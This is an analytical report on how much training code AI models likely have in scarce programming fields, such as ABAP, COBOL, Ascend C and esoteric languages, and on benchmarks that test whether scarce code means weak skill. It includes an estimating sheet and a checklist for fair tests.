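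This source probably favours fields with many freelancers, students and small firms. A chip designer whose employer buys enterprise licences contributes nothing to it, nor does a plant engineer who works entirely in a controller vendor's own editor. Even in well-covered fields, the fragments may show a model how people ask for help and which suggestions they accept, but not how a whole system fits together.

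*Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reports two votes held in July by members of Codeberg, a non-profit host for free software. In the first, they pledged that Codeberg would not use its projects' code or data to train generative AI. In the second, they voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to change the terms of use to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects.

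The pledge binds Codeberg but not the companies that crawl it. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues complain that AI companies' crawlers try to read every page, including old versions of files that have not changed. Codeberg now limits or blocks some traffic, which may leave gaps in what crawlers collect, but anyone can still copy a public project with a single command. Forecasters should therefore treat public code on Codeberg as probably collected by AI developers.

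The second vote may prove more useful for forecasting. If Codeberg enforces the ban, its repositories will contain less AI-written code than GitHub's, so growth in a field on Codeberg will be better evidence that people are publishing new work.

### Private code for sale

AI developers can also buy code. On 2 June 2026, 404 Media's *Google Is Quietly Buying Code From Play Store Developers to Train AI* reported that Google had emailed some Android app makers an offer to join a "confidential content offer pilot". TechRepublic's *Google Reportedly Wants Android App Code From Play Store Developers* (2026) adds that the request covered code from apps in active use. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), which draws on press reports, company statements and a court filing, says the offer also covered archived projects and let app makers keep their rights. Google's prices are not public.

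Failed companies are another source. SmarterArticles describes three cases:

- Turing, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and staff, announced Project Lazarus in December 2025. It buys entire private repositories from defunct startups, along with design documents, testing logs and internal wikis. It named financial technology, pharmaceuticals, manufacturing and software as its target sectors.
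- SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, opened a marketplace for their code and documents in April 2026. Sellers typically received between $10,000 and $100,000. The company had handled nearly 100 such deals by April and more than 150 by October.
- Google won an auction for the corporate data of Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that stopped flying in May 2026, with a bid of $10 million. The data includes about 30 million lines of code, as well as a far larger volume of emails and chat messages.

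These quantities are small compared with the public supply of code, but they could matter in a field where public code is scarce. If a line averages 40 characters, Spirit's code comes to about 1.2 gigabytes. That equals 0.6% of the Java in the training data for Lozhkov and colleagues' largest model, but a third of the Fortran. The effect of the purchase therefore depends on which languages the airline used and whether Google trains on the code.

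Buyers also want records of how code was developed, which public collections often lack. The Stack v2 includes discussions of proposed changes, but for most code it keeps only the latest version of a project. A company's private records can include failed attempts, reviewers' objections and the reasons for odd workarounds. SmarterArticles links the demand for such records to reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces. Buying them could therefore improve a model's skill in familiar fields more than it extends the model to new ones.

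Most of the reported trade seems to be in familiar fields. Android apps and the products of software startups use languages and libraries that are already abundant in public code. Spirit is more unusual, since an airline's internal systems may include the kind of scheduling, maintenance and booking software that companies seldom publish. Turing's interest in manufacturing and pharmaceuticals could also bring in scarcer material, but a manufacturing startup may have written software for planning orders or analysing sensor data without ever programming a production line.

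The trade is likely to miss fields whose code belongs to healthy companies. A payment of $100,000 matters a lot to the founders of a failed startup, but it is negligible to a bank that wants to protect its trading system. Confidentiality can also prevent a failed company from selling its code. A bankrupt chip designer, for instance, may be unable to sell files covered by its agreement with a factory. If the owner of the bottling plant went bankrupt, its conveyor programs might be offered for sale, but the firm that built the line could own part of them.

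Each purchase also helps only the buyer and anyone it supplies, so Google's deal with Spirit is not evidence of what an Anthropic or OpenAI model has learned about airlines. Developers keep many of these deals confidential, so the lack of a reported sale is only weak evidence that none took place.

### An estimating sheet

The estimate should be for one field and one model, because training cutoffs and private deals differ between developers. It covers code that people wrote, and leaves aside synthetic examples that a developer may have generated to fill a gap. The steps are:

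1. Find the model's training cutoff, and count the field's public repositories from before that date.
2. Sample their licences and work out how much would survive each of the three licence policies.
3. Open some of the files. Note whether they are binary, machine-generated or nearly identical to one another, since filters may have removed them.
4. Look for private sources open to this developer, such as purchases, agreements with a platform's owner and data from its own coding assistant.
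5. Grade the public and private evidence separately and take the higher grade.

The thresholds below are rough judgements. A field near a boundary should get the less certain grade, "possible".

| Grade | Evidence from public code | Evidence from private code | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Thousands of repositories predate the cutoff, and many would survive a filter that accepts only permissive licences. | The developer or a partner confirms training on code from this field. | Rust libraries, for any recent general-purpose model |
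| Possible | Hundreds of repositories predate the cutoff, or most of the code survives only if the developer accepts unlicensed or copyleft files. | The developer has bought such code or offered to, or many people in the field use an assistant that trains on their data. | Airline operations software, for Google's models after the Spirit purchase |
| Unlikely | At most a few dozen repositories predate the cutoff, or ordinary filters would remove nearly all the files. | The owners are still in business, contracts restrict sharing, and nobody has reported a sale. | Bottling-plant control programs, for a developer with no agreement with a controller vendor or plant owner |

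## Measuring whether scarce code means weak skill

An exposure grade is a forecast about training data, so a model might still do well in a field graded "unlikely". To test the link between exposure and skill, researchers set the same programming tasks in several languages and compare a model's scores. If a model solves a problem in Python but not in Racket, it understands the problem, so the failure must be related to Racket.

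That still leaves several possible explanations for the lower score:

- The model trained on less Racket code.
- Racket is harder to write, even for someone who knows it.
- The model remembers published answers to these problems in Python.
- The Racket version of the test is harder, because of how the researchers chose, translated or marked the tasks.

Only the first explanation supports the claim that scarce code means weak skill, and the tests differ in which of the others they rule out. They also differ in age, and the newest model in any of them is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March 2026. The tests are therefore better evidence about how exposure relates to skill than about how weak the best models of late 2026 are.

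### Nine languages and a threshold

Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, tested five models on 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Each model wrote one solution to each problem in each of nine languages, and LeetCode's system marked the solutions. The models range from GPT-4o-mini, released in July 2024, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, from mid-2025. The table gives pass@1 for two of them.

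| Language | Public repositories with over 100 stars | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (mid-2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8% | 67.9% |
| JavaScript | 172,000 | 75.7% | 64.5% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.4% | 68.7% |
| C++ | 85,000 | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.8% | 50.2% |
| C | 42,000 | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2% | 51.8% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3% | 1.3% |
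| Racket | 450 | 20.8% | 17.1% |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If *d* is the difference between a language's rank by repositories and its rank by score, and *n* is the number of languages, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

For DeepSeek-V3, the squared rank differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/720, or about 0.88. JavaScript accounts for 9 of the 14, because it ranks second by repositories and fifth by score.

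Despite this high correlation, the scores seem to drop sharply below some threshold rather than decline steadily as code gets scarcer. Python has about five times as many of these repositories as Rust, but DeepSeek-V3 scores only 9 points higher in Python. Rust has 32 times as many as Erlang, and the model scores 47 points higher in Rust. For each tenfold drop in repositories, the score falls by about 12 points from Python to Rust, 31 from Rust to Erlang and 8 from Erlang to Racket. Without Erlang and Racket, the rank correlation across the remaining seven languages is 0.75, which chance would produce more than one time in twenty.

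This test can't pinpoint the threshold because it includes no language with between 1,200 and 38,000 such repositories. The drop could be abrupt or just a steeper part of a gradual decline. Its size also depends on task difficulty. In Erlang, DeepSeek-V3 solved about half of the easy problems but only 5% of the hard ones, compared with 89% and 59% in Python.

Gu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 scored 44.8 points higher on average in five popular languages than in four less popular ones. But in their table, the model averages 76.3% across Python, C++, C, Java and JavaScript and 48.3% across Go, Rust, Erlang and Racket, a gap of 28.0 points. The reported gaps for the other four models are also too large. Leaving Go out of the less popular group reproduces three of the five reported gaps to within half a point, so the calculation may date from a version of the study without Go. However,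 the gap for DeepSeek-V3 would then be 37.5 points, which is still smaller than the reported 44.8.

Forecasters should use the 28-point figure, but even that average is misleading because nearly all of the gap comes from Erlang and Racket. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 74.0% in Go and Rust, only about two points below the popular group.

Some of the low scores may also reflect how the answers were marked. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Turbo failed every Erlang problem, including the 765 easy ones. They may have very little skill in the language, but a formatting mistake repeated in every answer, such as an extra line that LeetCode rejects, would give the same result. Four of the five models also did better in Racket than in Erlang, although Racket has fewer repositories.

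Error types don't settle whether scarce code means weak skill. According to Gu and colleagues, failures in popular languages are mostly wrong answers or crashes, while those in scarce languages are mostly compile errors, where the toolchain rejects the program before running it. But even in Java and C++, compile errors make up nearly 80% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures, compared with 95% in Erlang and 88% in Racket. The model has no compile errors in Python or JavaScript, probably because LeetCode counts syntax errors in those languages as crashes. For DeepSeek-V3, the columns for wrong answers and compile errors appear to be swapped.

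Memorization is harder to rule out, because many people have published LeetCode solutions in Python and Java and far fewer have in Erlang. Gu and colleagues treat overlap between the test problems and the training data as a sign of how well that data covers a language. They also say they chose problems newly released in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a set of 3,011 free problems, since LeetCode adds only a few hundred a year. The test may therefore overstate how much better a model would do in Python than in Erlang on an unpublished problem.

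### New languages with familiar designs

Giagnorio and colleagues provide better evidence that scarcity itself causes failures. Gleam and MoonBit resemble mainstream languages enough that a programmer who knows Rust or Java could read much of their code. Both languages are also new, so models are unlikely to have memorised answers in them. If a model fails in these languages on tasks it can solve in Python, neither unusual language design nor memorisation is a likely explanation.

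Each model attempted the same tasks ten times in every language. The prompt described a function and gave its first line, including its name and the types of its inputs and output, but no documentation or solved examples. The table shows pass@1 on the 227 hardest tasks.

| Language | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B (November 2024) | o3-mini (January 2025) | Qwen 3 32B (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
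| Python | 78% | 71% | 89% | 70% |
| Java | 59% | 73% | 86% | 65% |
| R | 55% | 48% | 80% | 40% |
| Lua | 65% | 62% | 69% | 55% |
| Haskell | 54% | 32% | 84% | 27% |
| Julia | 52% | 48% | 73% | 45% |
| Racket | 32% | 33% | 52% | 28% |
| Gleam | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| MoonBit | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Scores in the low-resource languages range from 27% to 84% and overlap with those in the high-resource ones. For instance, o3-mini did almost as well in Haskell as in Java, though Haskell has less than a hundredth as many repositories. But no model did nearly as well in Gleam or MoonBit as in Racket.

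This threshold pattern resembles the one in the LeetCode test. From Python to Racket, o3-mini's score falls by about 12 points for every tenfold drop in repositories. Racket has about 40 times as many repositories as Gleam had by March 2024, and the score falls by 52 points between Racket and Gleam, or roughly 32 points for every tenfold drop.

However, Racket's position differs between the two tests. DeepSeek-V3 solved 21% of the LeetCode problems in Racket, whereas o3-mini solved 52% of the hardest tasks here. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the threshold number of repositories for one model or set of tasks applies to another.

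Stronger models seem to learn more from a small amount of code. The best and worst models are 19 points apart in Python and 57 points apart in Haskell. However, o3-mini did no better than the others when there was almost no code to learn from.

Similarity to a common language may also matter. In 11 of 12 comparisons (four models on three sets of tasks), the models did better in Lua than in R, although R has more repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest this is because Lua is more like Python than R is. Lua has more starred repositories, so another possible explanation is that it has as much good code as R.

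On the two easier sets, the models scored between 5% and 20% in Gleam and MoonBit. Some of these tasks require almost no knowledge of the language. One asks for the volume of a cube. The prompt supplies the function's first line, so the model only has to multiply the side by itself twice, in a line that would also work in Java. On an easy test, a model can therefore appear to have started learning a language when it is only applying what it knows of another.

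Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors. They made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and up to 90% of o3-mini's. The share was usually below 10% in better-known languages, though it was around 30% in Java. Scarce code would produce this pattern, because a model can reuse an algorithm it learned from Python but has to learn Gleam's syntax from Gleam code. Fixing the syntax would not necessarily make these programs work, since they may also contain logical errors.

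The models had no documentation, so these scores measure what they had learned in training. They don't measure how well a model would do after reading the manual, which would indicate how quickly a gap can be closed.

### Languages that are hard by design

Sharma and Chopra supplied documentation. EsoLang-Bench has 80 problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels, and a program must produce exactly the right output on six tests to pass. The models were o4-mini and Qwen3-235B from 2025, and Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 from early 2026. The best of them solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in the five esoteric languages.

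That best score came from GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, a language whose programs are laid out on a grid and can run in four directions. The model could revise each program up to five times after seeing the errors. No model solved any problem above the easiest level in any of the five languages, with any prompting method. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one point on average.

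One objection is that these languages are hard by design. Brainfuck has eight commands and no named variables or functions, so even adding two numbers can take a long program. Sharma and Chopra attribute the difficulty more to the exotic syntax than to the lack of training data. A score near zero could therefore mean either that the model has never learned the language or that anyone would find it very hard to write without mistakes.

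Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone does not reduce scores to almost nothing, because AI systems have solved Olympiad mathematics problems, discovered new algorithms and written good Rust. But these are mostly hard problems in familiar notation, whereas EsoLang-Bench contains short, standard problems in very awkward notation. Rust is less common than Python, but its designers meant people to use it. Sharma and Chopra also wrote working solutions to most of the problems using the same documentation. Their solutions show that the tasks are possible, but they tested no other programmers, so it is unclear how hard people would find the tasks.

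The repository counts within the test don't support scarcity as the main cause either:

| Language | Repositories tagged with the language | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The rank correlation across the five languages is only 0.10. Sharma and Chopra group Befunge-98 with Brainfuck as relatively well covered and place Whitespace among the scarcest languages, although Whitespace has more tagged repositories than Befunge-98. Five languages are too few to rule out a relationship, but they provide no evidence for one.

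Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that proving that scarce code causes weak skill would take a controlled experiment. Researchers could invent two small languages of equal complexity, train a model on a lot of code in one and very little in the other, and then test it on both. Any difference in scores would come from the difference in the amount of training code.

Sharma and Chopra also limited each response to 32,000 tokens, which they chose so that even long programs would fit. In a later experiment, a working Brainfuck program for adding two integers was 24,500 characters long. If a model's reasoning counts towards the limit, as it usually does, a model that reasons at length could reach the limit before finishing its answer.

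### The same problems with tools

The later experiment changes how a forecaster should read those low scores. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. They dropped Unlambda because its interpreter, the program that runs the code, was too slow. An agent could test its work without limit and submit up to three answers per problem. Each submission returned the number of hidden tests passed.

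| Language | GPT-5.4, best result from prompting | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5, best result from prompting | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

With tools but no new training, GPT-5.4 went from solving almost none of the problems to solving nearly all of them. Scores rose most in Whitespace, a language in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. In the earlier test, the models scored zero in Whitespace and kept adding visible characters that the interpreter rejected. With tools, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all solved every Whitespace problem, so the earlier score was a poor guide to what a model could achieve in the language.

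In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the code instead of writing it directly, a technique called metaprogramming. When Claude Opus 4.6 first tried to add two integers in Brainfuck, it wrote 1,884 characters by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated the 24,500-character solution that passed. A generator can name memory cells and reuse working pieces of code, neither of which Brainfuck allows.

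When Sharma and colleagues banned this technique, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. JavaScript and Rust worked about as well as Python for writing the generators, although Opus 4.6 did somewhat worse with Rust. GPT-5.4 therefore scored about 6% from prompting, 36% as an agent writing Brainfuck directly and 99% with a generator. The prompting and agent tests used different set-ups, so the tools may not explain all of the gain from 6% to 36%.

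Skill in a common language can make up for scarce code in another if the model is good enough and can run what it writes. With the same tools, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% across the four languages and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. A test on mainstream code would not have predicted this difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in Python projects, GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% and Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8%.

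The problems were short, and a free interpreter gave immediate feedback. An engineer who works with a vendor's controller may have no simulator that an agent can use to check its code, in which case the prompting results may be the better guide.

Results like these also go out of date quickly. The EsoLang-Bench project website lists the coding agent Codex's 13.8% in Brainfuck as the highest score in any one language, but the June 2026 paper reports a much higher score. Sharma and Chopra planned to retest every model on new private problems from November 2026, so a forecaster should look for those results before relying on either set of scores.

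### Two results in the opposite direction

In some tests, models do better in a less common language than in a widely used one. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested over 30 models on 3,920 problems in 20 languages. Claude Opus 4 solved 80.3% of the problems in Elixir, a language used mainly for web services and messaging, and 40.3% of those in Python.

The Python and Elixir problems were different. DeepSeek models wrote most of the test. For six languages, including Python, they started from real code and wrote solutions, tests and problem descriptions. For the other 14, they translated problems that they had not used elsewhere, and the Elixir problems came from leftover Python ones. Claude Opus 4 averaged 44.6% in the first six languages and 55.6% in the other 14, so the method used to create the problems may have affected the scores.

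They also removed easy problems unevenly across languages. They had an older model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempt each problem ten times and discarded any that it solved every time. Chou and colleagues suggest that this filter missed many easy problems in less common languages because the model was weak in them. It probably failed some easy Elixir problems at least once, so those problems stayed in the test and raised the scores of better models.

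A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The filter removed 25.1% of the Python problems. Suppose that Claude Opus 4 would have solved all of those, and that the filter removed nothing in Elixir. The model's Python score without the filter would then have been

0.749 × 40.3% + 25.1% = 55.3%.

These assumptions favour the filter as an explanation, and under them it accounts for about 15 of the 40 points. Chou and colleagues found a similar figure in a separate check. In a sample from six languages, two rounds of filtering lowered the scores of five models by about 12 to 18 points.

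Faulty problems may explain some of the rest. Human reviewers judged 87.6% of the problems in the six original languages valid, but they did not review Elixir. Together, the models solved 97.5% of the Elixir problems but only 63.3% of the Python ones, which suggests that many of the Python problems are very hard or broken. Translation may also have favoured easier problems, if harder ones were more likely to produce Elixir code that didn't run.

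The gap is much smaller in AutoCodeBench-Lite, a subset from which the researchers dropped problems that the models had solved fewer than twice in total, and then many of the easiest. Claude Opus 4 scored 65.6% in Elixir and 56.9% in Python. The subset has only 61 Elixir problems and 65 Python problems, so the 8.7-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points and may not be real. Choosing problems by how many models solved them also tends to even out scores across languages, so this subset can't show which language the model knows better.

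AutoCodeBench is weak evidence that Claude Opus 4 was better at Elixir than at Python. It is much stronger evidence that the model was competent in Elixir, since it solved about 159 of the 198 Elixir problems. A language can be far less popular than Python and still have enough public code for a model to learn it.

In *IndustryCode*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test from private industrial code, which they rewrote so that models could not have memorised it. The test has 125 main problems divided into 579 sub-problems. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, solved 72.8% of the sub-problems in MATLAB, a commercial language for engineering calculations, and 61.8% of those in Python.

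The tasks differ here too. Most of the MATLAB problems concern operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling) or genetic algorithms (which search for good solutions by trial and selection), while the Python problems range from chemical engineering to finance. MATLAB code may also be less scarce than the language's commercial licence suggests, since universities have published a lot of it.

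The result also reverses on the main problems, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved 31.3% in MATLAB (apparently 5 of 16) and 36.5% in Python (apparently 23 of 63). On the sub-problems, 13 of the 21 model versions did better in MATLAB and 8 did better in Python.

The benchmark has only three main problems in Stata, a statistics language, and the scores imply that just two of them were used for testing. Zeng and colleagues still weight each language equally in the overall score, so solving one more Stata problem would raise a model's overall score on main problems by 12.5 points, compared with only 0.4 for one more Python problem.

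Zeng and colleagues conclude from the types of error that models reason well but lack training material from specialised industries. Of the failures, 32.8% were syntax errors, 30.2% were misunderstandings of the question, 19.6% were inventions such as functions that don't exist, and only 8.4% were reasoning errors. Syntax errors and invented functions fit their explanation, but a model can misunderstand a question for many other reasons.

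The results by field are more useful for a forecast. The models solved an average of 62% of sub-problems in finance and business but only 34% in semiconductors and microelectronics, where all the problems are in C++, one of the best-covered languages. The semiconductor figure is uncertain because that field has only four main problems. Still, a model can evidently know a language well and lack knowledge of the field, so a forecaster who tests only the language could miss this weakness.

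### A checklist for a fair test

Anyone testing a prediction of weakness can avoid most of these problems by planning for them:

1. Use the same tasks in every language. Have someone who knows each language check the translations, and include tasks that a model can't solve by borrowing a line from Java or Python.
2. Choose the tasks before any model attempts them. If a filter removes a task in one language, remove it in all of them.
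3. Include a comparison language that is about as hard to write but much more common. Without one, a low score can't distinguish scarcity from difficulty.
4. Decide whether to supply documentation and tools. Testing with neither measures what the model learned in training, while testing with both is closer to how an agent would work. Running each combination shows which kind of help matters.
5. Record whether each failure was a formatting mistake, a program that the toolchain rejected, a crash or a wrong answer. Read some of the failures by hand, especially if a model scores zero.
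6. Report the exact model, its release date, its settings and any limit on the length of its answers.
7. Report the uncertainty, and base it on the number of tasks. Running the same 80 tasks ten times shows how consistent a model is, but it doesn't show how the model would do on different tasks.

With matched tasks, the uncertainty is easy to calculate. Let *n* be the number of tasks, *b* the number that the model solves only in the common language and *c* the number that it solves only in the scarce one. Then

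gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

margin of error ≈ 2 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*.

Suppose a model attempts 80 tasks and solves 30 of them only in Python and 6 only in the scarce language. The gap is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so the true difference probably lies between 17 and 43. That is enough to show the model is weaker in the scarce language, but not whether the weakness is moderate or severe.

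## Testing four commercial fields: business software, AI chips, chip design and factory control

Business software, AI chips, chip design and factory control matter far more commercially than Gleam, Racket and Brainfuck, which few companies depend on. Testing models in these four fields is also harder, because the tools or hardware often belong to a vendor, while the three languages are free to download. The strongest evidence that models are weaker where public code is scarce comes from AI chips, because researchers have given the same models the same tasks on a platform with plenty of public code and on one with little. The tests below include no such comparison for the other three fields.

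### Business software: ABAP and COBOL

Many large companies keep their accounts, orders and stock in software from SAP. They adapt it by writing code in ABAP, a language SAP owns. That code describes how one business works, so it rarely leaves the firm. SAP and Nvidia employees wrote in 2025 that general-purpose models often get ABAP's syntax wrong because the language is closed-source and little training data is available for it.

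Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation*, tested eight models on 180 tasks in August and September 2025. They adapted 164 of the tasks from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises that OpenAI published in 2021. The other 16 came from practical work with SAP database tables. The prompt gave the SAP version and some style rules, but no documentation or solved examples.

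The code ran on a developer trial version of SAP's own software. The system first created the class that holds the code, then checked its syntax, then ran unit tests to check its results. If any step failed, the model received the error message and tried again, for up to five rounds. Each model attempted every task from scratch ten times, for a total of 1,800 runs per model.

| Model | First attempt | After two rounds of feedback | After five rounds | The 16 database tasks, after five rounds |
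|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.1% | 52.8% | 74.7% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.3% | 58.7% | 77.1% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 11.7% | 17.9% | 20.9% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.0% | 10.1% | 13.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.1% | 20.1% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.4% | 26.3% | 46.2% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 3.7% | 20.8% | 26.3% |
| Codestral 22B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Scarce ABAP code is a plausible cause of the low first-attempt scores. By 2025 leading models could solve nearly all the HumanEval problems in Python, so they knew the algorithms. Most of their failed ABAP answers were rejected by SAP's syntax check (85% for GPT-5 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4), which is the kind of failure scarce code would produce. The rest compiled but failed the unit tests. However, the study didn't test the models in Python under the same conditions, so it can't show how large the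 gap between the two languages is.

First-attempt scores were also a poor guide to how well a model would do with feedback. Qwen3-Coder started in third place and gained only nine points over five rounds, while GPT-OSS-120B started near the bottom and gained 45. A forecaster who expects developers to work with SAP's error messages should therefore test with those messages. The scores after five rounds may still overstate how well the models would do in everyday work, because the feedback also included which unit tests had failed, and a developer who hasn't written tests can't supply that information.

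The database tasks are closer to real SAP work, but they were not clearly harder for the models. GPT-5 solved 68% of them after five rounds, compared with 78% of the other tasks. With only 16 database tasks, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 23 points. GPT-OSS-120B did better on the database tasks than on the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 11% of them on the first attempt, roughly half its overall rate. For every database task, some models failed and at least one succeeded.

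Twenty of the 180 tasks were never solved by any model, and some of these look too easy for a scarcity of public code to explain the failure. If the tasks keep HumanEval's numbering, as their categories suggest, the unsolved ones include finding the largest number in a list and joining a list of strings. All but one of the 20 involve lists, which ABAP stores as tables with a declared type. If a test required one table type and the models used another, good code would fail every time. Without these 20 tasks, GPT-5 would have scored 22% on the first attempt and 87% after five rounds. Codestral's zero scores are also weak evidence of its ability to write ABAP, because it mixed explanations into its code and the test system often couldn't separate them.

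COBOL has no single owner, but much of it runs on IBM mainframes, the large computers that process transactions for banks and governments. Customers hold most of the code, as they do with ABAP. In 2024 the start-up bloop converted 146 HumanEval problems into COBOL for a test called COBOLEval. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 solved 13 of them, or 9%, and only 70 of its programs compiled. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 solved 67% of the original Python problems.

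Part of that difference may come from COBOL itself, whose rigid layout means a small formatting mistake can break a program. COBOLEval also used a free compiler and short exercises, so it did not test the transaction and database software that surrounds a real mainframe program. GPT-4 is now several generations old. Its score is good evidence that a large gap once existed, but a forecaster would need to rerun the test on a current model to learn whether the gap remains.

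### AI chips: CUDA and Ascend C

In this field, a kernel is a small program that runs on a chip and carries out one neural network operation, such as multiplying two matrices. It is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. Engineers call the operation an operator. Yu, Zang and colleagues explain in *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that kernel quality often affects an AI system's speed and cost more than the chip's peak performance does.

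Nvidia owns CUDA, the platform for programming its chips, yet public CUDA code is plentiful. Yu and colleagues list many sources a model can learn from, including Nvidia's CUTLASS library, the FlashAttention kernels and the PyTorch framework. Like Apple, Nvidia sells hardware that becomes more useful as others write code for it, so it can own the platform without making code for it scarce.

Huawei's Ascend chips are neural processing units (NPUs), built for AI work. Developers write kernels for them in Ascend C, using Huawei's CANN toolkit. Ascend C has far less public code than CUDA, but some is available. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open test of 53 operators that Huawei maintains alongside its official code. Huawei hosts the test on GitCode rather than GitHub, under its own licence. A training collection could miss such code if it drew only on GitHub or accepted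 only familiar permissive licences.

Ascend C is also harder to write. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MultiKernelBench*, show the same kernel, which adds two lists of numbers, on several platforms. In CUDA, each of many parallel threads works out its own position in the lists and adds one pair of numbers. In Ascend C, the programmer has to:

1. divide the lists into tiles that fit in the chip's small, fast memory;
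2. copy each tile in;
3. add the numbers;
4. copy the result out, using queues to keep the stages in order.

The hardware also imposes rules that a CUDA programmer would not expect. For instance, Ascend C copies data in blocks of 32 bytes. Fifty 16-bit numbers take 100 bytes, which is not a multiple of 32, so the programmer has to round up to 64 numbers, or 128 bytes. *AgenticCANN* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model's kernel broke this rule, compiled without errors and then crashed with a memory fault.

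#### The same tasks on both platforms

*Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the same tasks in CUDA and Ascend C. The tasks came from KernelBench, an established set that defines each operator with a working PyTorch version. A model passed a task if at least one of its four attempts gave the right results.

| Model | Tasks | CUDA | Ascend C |
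|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Simple | 92% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | Harder | 90% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Simple | 50% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Harder | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Simple | 46% | 7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Harder | 10% | 0% |

Each level has 100 tasks, so GPT-5.2's 78-point gap on the simple ones has a margin of error of about 8 to 12 points and is too large to be due to chance. The difficulty of the operators cannot explain it either, because GPT-5.2 did almost as well in CUDA on the harder tasks as on the simple ones. The weaker models' zeros are less informative, because those models also failed about nine in ten of the harder tasks in CUDA.

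Zheng and colleagues conclude that models rely on memorised patterns and do not really learn to program new hardware. Their later results count against the second half of that claim. GPT-5.2 solved 11% of the 200 Ascend C tasks when it had one example in the prompt and thirty independent attempts per task. It solved 83% with the same number of attempts when it had error messages and a growing store of experience from other tasks. The model's training hadn't changed, so it must have learned a good deal about the platform as it worked.

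Even with this help, a gap remained between CUDA and Ascend C. On 70 operators related to attention, the step in which a language model relates words to one another, the system used the same method and solved 97% in CUDA but 79% in Ascend C. The difference of about 19 points could reflect knowledge the system still lacked, or the extra difficulty of writing Ascend C.

#### Scarce code or a hard programming model

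Researchers can separate the two explanations by keeping the language fixed and changing only the information the model is given about it. Qiu and colleagues did this with AgenticCANN, a system that gives a model structured notes about Ascend C and lets it revise its kernels over several generations. They measured how many kernels compiled and produced the right numbers.

The best-known result concerns elementwise operators, which apply the same calculation to each number separately. With no notes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced valid kernels for 8 of 14 such operators, or 57%. Adding example kernels raised this to 10, and adding the full notes raised it to 12, or 86%. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because on 14 operators a gain of four has a margin of error of more than three. But the detailed results also cover a second version of the system and two repeat runs. The three runs without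 notes solved 8, 9 and 9 operators, and the three with full notes solved 12 each. The gain therefore looks real, though small in absolute terms.

The 86% figure covers only part of the benchmark. Qiu and colleagues set out to test 54 operators, but report that about 40 used up their budget for model calls without a reported result. The system is therefore known to have succeeded on about 12 of the 54, or 22%, though a larger budget might have raised that rate.

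A smaller experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered more types of operator:

| Operator | Type | Attempts that produced a valid kernel |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | Elementwise | 100% |
| RMSNorm | Normalisation, which rescales a set of numbers | 100% |
| LayerNorm | Normalisation | 90% |
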